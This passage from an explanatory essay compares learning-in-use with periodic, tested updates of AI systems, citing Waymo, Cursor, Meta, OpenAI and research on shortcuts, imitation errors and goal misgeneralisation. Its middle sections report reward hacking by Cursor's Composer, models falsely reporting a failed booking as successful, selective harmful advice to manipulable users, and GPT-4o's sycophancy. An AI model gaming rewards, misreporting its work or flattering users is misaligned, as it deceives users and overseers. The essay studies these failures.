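The changes in physics most closely resemble a wet floor, but the gains there were small compared with the variation between sets of attempts. The frozen model already coped with these changes. Wang and colleagues suggest that it could infer the new physics from the last three frames it had seen, in which case it was responding rather than learning. The gains in new mazes were much larger, but they depended on which layers the researchers updated, and the best choice varied by task. An engineer would have to choose the layers before knowing what the robot would encounter.

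The researchers also varied the amount of training. With 1,000 recorded runs of a single shape, the frozen model succeeded 28.1% of the time on that shape and the updating one 60.8%. A frozen model trained on 16,000 runs succeeded only 43.5% of the time. Training on more shapes also helped. With updating on and 16,000 runs in total, a model trained on four shapes succeeded with 51.9% of new shapes, compared with 45.8% for a model trained on one. Updating helped little when the researchers recoloured the block or the fixed marker beside it, probably because the model had relied on colour to tell them apart.

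The extra computing took between 0.01 and 0.03 seconds per plan on a data-centre chip, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. But every attempt started from the same trained model, and the system discarded its updates when the attempt ended, so a bad update could affect only a few dozen rounds of planning. Silver and Sutton's agents would keep their updates for years, and these experiments did not test how a model would behave after that much change.

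## The case for learning from use but releasing updates in checked steps

AdaJEPA discarded its updates after each attempt, while Silver and Sutton's agents would keep theirs for years. Supporters of periodic updating would also keep what a system learns in use, but only in a new version that has passed its tests. EASA's proposed rules would allow this.

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a company runs fifty delivery robots, and some have begun to slide past their stop lines. The robots keep the same weights while they record the speed, camera image and stopping distance for every stop. Engineers discard records from faulty sensors and train a new version on a separate computer. They test it on wet floors, and on dry ones in case the new training has made the robots worse at something they did well. Next they install it on two robots and compare these with the other forty-eight for a few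 days. If the two do well, the rest get the new version, and the company keeps the old one in case it needs to switch back.

The trial on two robots will catch common faults but probably not rare ones. Together the robots make 120 stops a day, so a fault that occurs at one stop in a hundred has a 70% chance of appearing on the first day. A fault that occurs at one stop in 10,000 would take an average of 83 days to appear. The company depends on the tests it ran before the trial to catch faults that rare.

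Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle of this kind for driverless taxis. A model called the Critic flags poor driving in the logs. The company then generates a better response to each flagged event and adds it to the training data. It tests the retrained driving model on similar events in a simulator, and the Critic checks whether the fault is gone. Waymo also trains the driving model by reinforcement learning in the simulator, where crashes injure no one. The new version goes on the road only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

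In the simulator, other cars react to what the new version does. A recording alone would be a poor test because the cars in it can't react. Waymo (2026) shows one simulation that starts from a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way and continues with model-generated camera and laser images. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic examines millions of road miles and tens of billions of simulated miles a week.

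*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company runs each candidate software release through a set of simulated near-collisions and checks whether its collisions and serious injuries meet fixed criteria. Before driverless service starts in a new setting, engineers also compare simulated results with test-track results. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), if the analysis finds a critical problem, the company delays the change until it has dealt with the problem.

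These tests are only as good as the simulator. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, another driverless-vehicle company, gives its own simulator a realism score of 99.7%, and that other companies do not publish similar measurements. Waymo says that without a good Critic the driving model would risk "grading its own homework", but the Critic is built on the same foundation model as the driving model and the simulator. If that model is wrong about some kind of road user, all three might share the mistake. Waymo also uses complaints from riders and residents, which are a more independent check.

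Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That figure covers the whole system, including its sensors and maps, so it cannot show how much the update cycle contributes, but it suggests that a company can learn from use in this way and still run a safe service.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs a much faster cycle for Composer, a model that writes and edits software. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described it in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. Although the method is called real-time RL, each version of Composer keeps the same weights while it serves users, so this is a fast form of periodic updating.

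The editor records how people respond to the current version, across billions of tokens (the word fragments that the model reads and writes). Cursor converts these responses into rewards, uses them to calculate a change to all of the model's weights, and tests the new version. The tests include CursorBench, which AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026) describes as private engineering tasks, drawn mostly from Cursor's own code and kept out of training. If the scores have not dropped significantly, Cursor releases the new version to users. The process takes about five hours.

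Cursor wants data from real use because it can simulate a programmer's computer far more easily than the programmer. The short update cycle helps because the training method works best on data from the same version of the model that is being trained. Jackson and colleagues say that data from earlier versions makes training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

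Cursor has not published Composer's exact reward, but Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gave a simplified version of the one behind an earlier product. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept or ignore it. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

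0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. With a more complicated reward of this type, a new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and ignored far fewer.

Cursor ran A/B tests on Composer, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. The updated model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor gave no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures. The first two figures measure users' reactions, which the reward is also based on, so they are weak evidence about faults that users tend not to notice, such as security holes.

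### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor discarded any training example that contained a broken call. Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at the task, because this avoided the negative reward. Suppose that success scores 1 and failure scores −1. A real attempt with probability p of success then scores 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below one half. A discarded example counts for roughly 0, so a broken call was the better choice on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

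In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, with no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. This was harder to correct because a good assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous. But under this reward, asking another question never became worse than getting on with the work, and the share of responses with edits would have collapsed without intervention. Engineers spotted the trend in monitoring and changed the reward. By mid-2026, Cursor was also testing directly whether its models asked questions and trusted the user at the right times, according to AI Engineer.

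Both hacks let Composer avoid a difficult task without penalty, even though its users had asked for the task to be done. Tab's reward works because of the same feature. Tab earns zero when it makes no suggestion, and its designers wanted it to make none when a suggestion would probably be wrong.

### Whether users expose the tricks

Jackson and colleagues accept that learning from live use gives a model more opportunities to game its reward, since every part of the system that collects and scores data might have a weakness. But they argue that the cheating is more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, so each attempted hack amounts to a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

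That last condition assumes away the problem, since a hack is possible only where the reward and the users' wishes differ. Cursor's own cases also give the argument limited support. Engineers found the clarifying questions by monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues do not say how they found the broken tool calls. Monitoring can also catch cheating in simulated training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that automated monitoring tools caught a later model, training on simulated tasks, recovering deleted code from leftover files instead of writing it again.

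An experiment at Meta provides further evidence against the argument. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They compared an ordinary version with two others, one that gave this signal a small weight and one that gave it a larger weight, and tested each version on at least a million user prompts.

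| Version | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on hearts | – | – | 0.72% |
| Small weight | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Larger weight | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model trained with the larger weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who had not finished. Hearts went up, so users' reactions did not expose the problem. The researchers found it by reading the models' replies, and a separate score based on expert judgments showed the fall in helpfulness.

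Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied more harmful behaviour, using simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one task, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful advice, and the model learned to recognise them from their background details and give them such advice while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change. The models were small and the users artificial, so the results do not show how often this happens in products, but they do show that the average over all users can look good while a few of them get dangerous advice.

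Cursor's argument is therefore sound for faults that users can see and dislike. Code is a favourable case, because a programmer can run it and will often delete it if it fails. The argument is much weaker when users enjoy the fault or can't see it. Even when users do notice and reject a fault, somebody has to experience it first. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided computing infrastructure for Composer, made a similar point in the Training Data podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. A failed simulation wastes some computing time, but a failure in live use gives a customer a bad experience, so a model has to be good before users can help train it.

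### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

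Before release, OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of test questions, checked it for safety, had experienced staff talk to it, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The fixed tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like it, but some of the staff thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Although OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, none of its release tests measured it. The company released the update because of the good test results, despite those staff members' impressions.

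The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured whether the model pleased people, which training had already rewarded through thumbs-up ratings. In Meta's experiment, too, the version that kept saying goodbye would have won a comparison based on hearts. A check is most useful when it measures something that training did not already reward, so the staff's vague doubts were more informative than they seemed.

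Keeping the old version ready limited the harm. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Even so, the update reached many people, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

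OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and said that behaviour problems could block a release. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix. A new test covers only the fault that prompted it, so the company has since developed a broader check. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last reply from recent conversations and having the new model write a replacement. Graders then count how often the new replies show misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.

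Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on several releases. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But across all twenty kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate than assuming nothing would change.

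Its largest error for that model was on a reward hack that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers think most of this error came from differences between the test software and the real product, which engineers can reduce.

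Rare faults are a more lasting problem. The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. If 500 million people each sent one message a week, a fault at that rate would still occur about 2,500 times a week.

### How long a fault lasts

The system does not change between releases, so it repeats its mistakes. Training Data's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis gave ten million rides in seven months, or about 47,000 a day. In a fleet that makes 50,000 trips a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 trips would occur about five times a day until a new version corrects it.

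| Time between releases | Occurrences before the next release |
|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1 |
| 1 day | 5 |
| 1 week | 35 |
| 30 days | 150 |
| 90 days | 450 |

These figures assume that the next release fixes the fault. If the fix misses one weekly release, the total rises from 35 to 70. Whether that is tolerable depends on the fault. Thirty-five awkward pick-ups would annoy some passengers, but a company whose cars had failed to detect a cyclist would have to take them off the affected roads rather than wait for the next release.

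When a fault is rare, cars that each learn only from their own experience would do worse than cars that receive a fix based on the whole fleet's records. Suppose a fleet has 2,500 cars that each make 20 trips a day, and each car would meet the fault about once in 500 days. Even if a car learned perfectly from one failure, that would prevent only repeat failures in the same car, which would be rare. Over 90 days the fleet would have about 410 failures, compared with 450 if no car learned anything and 35 if the company pooled the records and released a fix after a week. The cars could share each lesson immediately, but then a false lesson would also reach all 2,500 before anybody had checked it.

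Robots that learn on the job do better, however, when a condition is common in one place and absent elsewhere. On a newly wet floor, a delivery robot with weekly updates slides past its stopping line all week, while one that adjusts after each stop soon removes most of its error. Engineers who pool data from many buildings may never notice the problem on that floor.

A shorter interval between releases reduces repeated failures, but it also leaves less time to find out whether a release was any good. One difficulty is that user feedback can be sparse. Han and colleagues tested each version on a million prompts, but users left hearts on only about one reply in a thousand, so the 9.7% increase in hearts had a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 19%. A company with less traffic could not measure such a change in a few hours.

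Some consequences also take time to appear. OpenAI blamed its flattering update partly on too much attention to short-term feedback. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, told Training Data that Cursor will have to lengthen its cycle as the model takes on longer tasks. If a bad edit takes a week to cause a failure, a five-hour cycle could release more than thirty newer versions before anybody complains, and engineers would have to work out which ones still had the fault.

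## Why trained systems fail in situations their training left out

A periodically updated system doesn't change between releases, so it can fail in unfamiliar situations just as a system that is never updated can. Some of these failures result from how training works, so engineers can expect them even when they can't say where they will occur.

### Rules that fit the examples but differ elsewhere

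Training lowers a model's average error on the examples it receives. Usually many rules fit those examples equally well, and nothing in the examples favours the one the designers intended.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer indicated shape, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes.

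Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it succeeds on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ, so an ordinary held-out test can't reveal one. The 3/n rule doesn't help either, since 3,000 clean trials with the stars in their usual corners support the position rule and the shape rule equally.

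Geirhos and colleagues also describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there. Suppose, with invented figures, that two hospitals each supply half the data, and that 90% of scans from the first show pneumonia but only 10% from the second do. A model that answers "pneumonia" whenever the first hospital's token is visible, and "healthy" otherwise, is right 90% of the time without using any information about the lungs. At a third hospital, which doesn't use the token, it would label every scan healthy.

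The design of a network affects which shortcuts it learns. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used the position of the stars. But standard image networks rely heavily on texture. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a cat with an elephant's skin, which such networks label an elephant. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) likewise concludes that networks tend to learn easy features instead of the ones that define an object. Collecting more data of the same kind may not help, because if nearly every photograph of a cow includes grass, most new ones will too.

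### Confidence far from the training data

A machine that could recognise an unfamiliar situation could stop and call for help. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the obvious signal to use, the model's own confidence, can be badly wrong for a common type of network.

A ReLU network consists of units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the outputs are straight-line functions of the input. Now take an input x, which is a list of numbers, and multiply all of them by a growing factor α. There are only finitely many combinations of on and off, and an input moving in a straight line can't return to a combination it has left. Beyond some point, then, nothing switches again,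 and the score for class k is

scoreₖ = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ and aₖ no longer change. The network's confidence in a class is e raised to that class's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. The gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to α, so confidence in the top class approaches 100%. With two classes and a gap of 0.5α, it is 62% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20, although the input has only become stranger.

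The result holds for almost every x, provided that no two classes have the same v. It doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum, so Hein and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and showed it other images. They then repeated the experiment with a training method that also pushed the network to be unsure about random noise, including noise they had adjusted to raise its confidence as far as possible. In the table, "wrongly accepted" is the share of other images that would be accepted as familiar with the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

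| Images shown | Average confidence, ordinary training | Average confidence, noise training | Wrongly accepted, ordinary training | Wrongly accepted, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.8% | – | – |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% | 78.3% | 11.8% |
| Objects from other classes | 76.4% | 76.4% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.7% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 81.8% | 0.0% |
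| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100.0% | 11.2% | 100.0% | 0.8% |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%, so the new training worked almost perfectly on noise. It made almost no difference for photographs of other objects or of classrooms. Photographs are the harder case and probably the more important one for a working machine, since a wet floor looks much more like a dry floor than like static.

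Noise training also could not remove the effect Hein and colleagues had proved. They could still bring a network to 99.9% confidence by multiplying random noise by a large enough factor, though the typical factor rose from 8 to 45. They showed that a different design, which scores an input by its distance from stored examples, does have low confidence far from its data. They called guaranteeing the same for ordinary neural networks an open problem. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists noise training among the remedies, but notes that its simplest form needs many samples to cover everything outside the training data.

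These detection figures come from small image classifiers built in 2018, so they don't measure how good the best detectors are now. But they suggest that a detector's score on noise or house numbers is a poor predictor of whether it would notice a slightly unusual runway. Engineers therefore need to test it on inputs that closely resemble the approved ones.

### Mistakes that lead to further mistakes

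Suppose a delivery robot learns to steer by copying recordings of a human driver. The driver always kept to the middle of the corridor, so the recordings contain no views from beside the wall. If the robot drifts to one side, it sees something unfamiliar, steers less accurately and drifts further. Its own mistake has caused a distribution shift, although nothing in the corridor has changed.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the imitator's chance of a mistake at each step in the situations that the expert meets. If no step can cost more than 1, then

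imitator's cost ≤ expert's cost + T²ε

The extra error can grow with the square of the number of steps, T, because a mistake can happen at any step and spoil every step after it. In some tasks it does grow this fast.

How much of the damage occurs depends on whether the system can recover. Take ε = 0.1% and T = 1,000. A robot that recovers at once spoils only one step with each mistake, so it spends an average of Tε = 1 step in error. A robot that never recovers is in error at step t unless all t steps so far have gone well, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵗ. Adding up the chance of being in error at each step gives

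T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ)/ε ≈ 368 steps

| Steps in the task | Average steps in error if it recovers at once | Average steps in error if it never recovers | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 100,000 |

The robot that never recovers makes 75 times as many errors when the task grows from 100 steps to 1,000. A robot that needed twenty steps to get back to the middle of the corridor would spend about 20 of the 1,000 steps in error, so even slow recovery greatly reduces errors.

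Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to teach an imitator to recover from its own mistakes. First the expert drives, and a program trains an imitator on the recording. Then the imitator drives, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The program adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new imitator on all of it, and repeats.

In Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, an imitator trained only on a human's laps kept falling off no matter how many laps it trained on, because the laps were so similar that they didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the imitator stopped falling after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings never showed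 how to get free. DAgger's later rounds included those situations, and the imitator learned to get out of them.

The proof behind DAgger uses the regret guarantees of online learning. In each round, the loss is the imitator's error in the situations its own actions have just led to. If average regret is low and some single policy (a rule for choosing actions) would do well across all the rounds, at least one of the imitators must do well in the situations it causes. This training can all happen before release, so the finished system doesn't have to keep learning. But DAgger requires an expert who will answer questions about awkward situations, and somewhere the imitator can get into them safely.

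### When longer tasks make imitation harder

The T² bound takes the error rate as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) examines how low that rate becomes when an imitator learns from n complete demonstrations. The paper studies training with the log loss, which is −log p when the model gives probability p to the expert's action. Summed over a demonstration, the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the expert's whole run. Training to reduce this loss therefore limits the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in the run. With N candidate policies, that chance is at most roughly (log N)/n, however long the task is.

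Even if one departure ruins the whole task, the expected loss is then about T(log N)/n, which grows with T rather than T². This is consistent with the figure of 368 steps, which assumed that ε stays at 0.1%, because longer demonstrations contain more evidence and so tend to reduce ε. Foster and colleagues showed that methods that consult the expert during training, such as DAgger, can't do better without further assumptions. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's relative performance did not get worse as the task got longer.

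Their result for T depends on an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, an imitator that uses the same weights at every step, and a set of candidates that includes the expert's own policy. The last condition is often false, since a human driver may react to a noise that the robot has no microphone to hear. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that if no candidate matches the expert exactly, the imitator's error can exceed the best candidate's by a factor proportional to T. This applies to any training method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including the next-word prediction used to train language models. A known statistical method avoids this growth, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

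The results are worse for robots whose steering angles and motor forces vary continuously, since an imitator will almost never reproduce such an action exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the machine naturally settles after a disturbance. In their proof, the expert's recordings are not enough to tell two machines apart, and the behaviour that steadies one fails to steady the other. Any smooth, predictable imitator that copies the recordings well will make one of the two unstable. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem, but if the machine is naturally unstable, in some cases no method that learns only from ordinary recordings can avoid it.

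Robot builders already had a partial remedy called action chunking, in which the robot predicts several actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before it looks again. Simchowitz and colleagues found that this reduced the growth of errors in simulation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) attributes the benefit to greater stability, because the robot has fewer chances to react badly to its own mistakes. The paper also shows that experts can teach recovery by adding random noise to their actions while recording, without the repeated rounds of questions that DAgger requires.

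Stability may not fully explain why action chunking helps. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, studied 90 simulated manipulation tasks. A robot that chose one action at a time, using an observation several steps old, did at least as well as one that carried out whole chunks. They attribute part of the benefit in other tasks to an averaging effect, since a model that learns to act on observations of many different ages behaves like a group of models. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, inserted small errors into robots' actions and found that the errors didn't reliably shrink, whether the robot finished its chunk or made a new plan. Goyal recommends training robots explicitly on the deviations they must recover from, which was also the purpose of DAgger.

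Errors can also accumulate in a robot's predictions. Suppose its world model is wrong by up to δ at each step, and each step can multiply the existing error by L. After H steps, the prediction may be wrong by as much as δ(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1). With δ = 1 mm and L = 1.1, that is about 16 mm after ten steps and 1.16 m after fifty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists short predictions and estimates of uncertainty among the usual remedies. One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and check whether their predictions differ. The book also warns that a system which plans inside a flawed model may exploit the flaws, choosing plans that look unusually good only because the model is wrong about them.

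### Actions that the record never tested

The same kind of mistake can occur when a system learns by reinforcement from a fixed record. Many such systems estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. When the record shows that the action earned a reward r and led to situation s′, the training program moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. If the record has no example of an action, its value is a guess, and taking the maximum tends to pick guesses that are too high.

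Suppose the record shows that braking gently is worth 6 points. It contains no examples of ten other ways to brake, each actually worth 5 points, and the system's estimates of their values have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 8.1, and the chance that at least one exceeds 6 is 97.5%. The system will almost certainly choose a worse action because it overestimates that action's value, and the formula will carry the inflated value back to earlier situations. A robot that learned by trial and error would try the action, receive 5 points and lower its estimate, but a robot learning from a fixed record never gets that feedback.

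In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) showed that a system can fail when it learns only from actions that another system chose. Using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they trained two learners at the same time with the same algorithm and data. Only one learner chose the actions that produced the data, and the other did much worse in every trial. When they gave a learner a million steps recorded from an expert, it soon began choosing other actions whose value it overestimated. A large and varied record did not solve the problem either.

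The proposed remedy, batch-constrained learning, keeps the system close to actions in the record. A second model proposes actions like those recorded in similar situations, and the system chooses the best of these after small adjustments. It also keeps two estimates of each action's value and gives more weight to the lower one. Researchers call a method pessimistic if it marks down poorly tested actions in this way. In the Hopper experiments and similar ones, this was the only method that always matched or beat whatever had produced the record. It did much better than a demonstrator that acted at random 30% of the time, so it was doing more than copying. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that a version of this method also beat the other algorithms tested on Atari games.

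A pessimistic system may never discover a good action that nobody recorded. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting without randomness, their method does at least as well as the source of the record when it starts from a recorded situation. That guarantee does not apply on a floor unlike any in the record. Online learning has an advantage here because it can correct an overestimate by trying the action, but a robot beside a staircase can't do that safely.

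### Skill in pursuit of the wrong goal

A system in a new situation may keep its abilities but use them for the wrong purpose, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

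Throughout training, running to the right had earned the agent exactly the same reward as collecting the coin, so it was a kind of shortcut. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which suggests that its goal was to move right rather than to reach the wall. The part of the system that estimated values, however, gave the highest value to being next to the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference.

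In goal misgeneralisation, unlike reward hacking, a system can pursue the wrong goal even though its designer specified the reward correctly. Composer's broken tool calls scored well on a badly designed reward, whereas CoinRun's reward was correct and the agent scored badly on it once the coin had moved. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable system with the wrong goal can do harm that an incapable one could not.

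A system can also learn to pursue a step towards the intended goal instead of the goal itself. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned rewards only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

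More varied training helped when it varied the right thing. Training on thousands of different CoinRun levels did not teach the agent to seek the coin, but placing the coin at random in 2% of them greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept heading for the usual corner until the goal's possible positions covered a fairly large area. Designers can't easily tell in advance how much variety will be enough, or which feature they have forgotten to vary.

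Average reward also gives rare cases little weight. If the coin is away from the end in only one level in 1,000, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of the average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore studies training meant to reduce the worst shortfall between what the agent achieves and what the best agent could achieve in the same environment. An agent that misses the coin has its largest shortfall in those rare levels, so training concentrates on them. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward but not when it approximately minimises this worst shortfall. In simple grid worlds, current training methods of this kind were more resistant to goal misgeneralisation, although they didn't always find the policy that minimises the worst shortfall. They also can't protect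 against situations that the training environments can't produce.

The order of training matters too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, most of them first on one object and then on another. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, many of them new to it. Which object an agent would choose more often could be predicted from a single score for each object in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent, trained to find a yellow line, had chosen a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

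The agents also kept preferences from the first stage through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If larger systems do the same, a company that updates its product by further training the previous version could pass on an old, unwanted goal without noticing. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy, though so far only in these small mazes.

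An agent that kept learning after release could in principle correct its goal if it received a signal that running to the wall no longer earned a reward. Many systems get no such signal in use. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE learned to seek the coin without one, by continuing to learn in levels where the coin had moved and it received no reward information. ACE had to see those levels first, which a system frozen before release cannot do.

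## How often fixed systems meet such situations, and whether broader training helps

Researchers deliberately caused most of the failures in games and simulations, so those failures don't show how often a fixed system fails in ordinary work. Driverless cars provide better evidence, because American agencies investigate their crashes and companies must report safety defects.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

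On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a detailed timeline of what the car's software did. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with that label, such as continuing along a lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary.

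| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
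| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

Her earlier positions would have shown that she was moving sideways across the road, but the software discarded them each time it gave her a new label. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk if it had continuously labelled them a pedestrian. It never labelled her a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, she was not at a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalkers.

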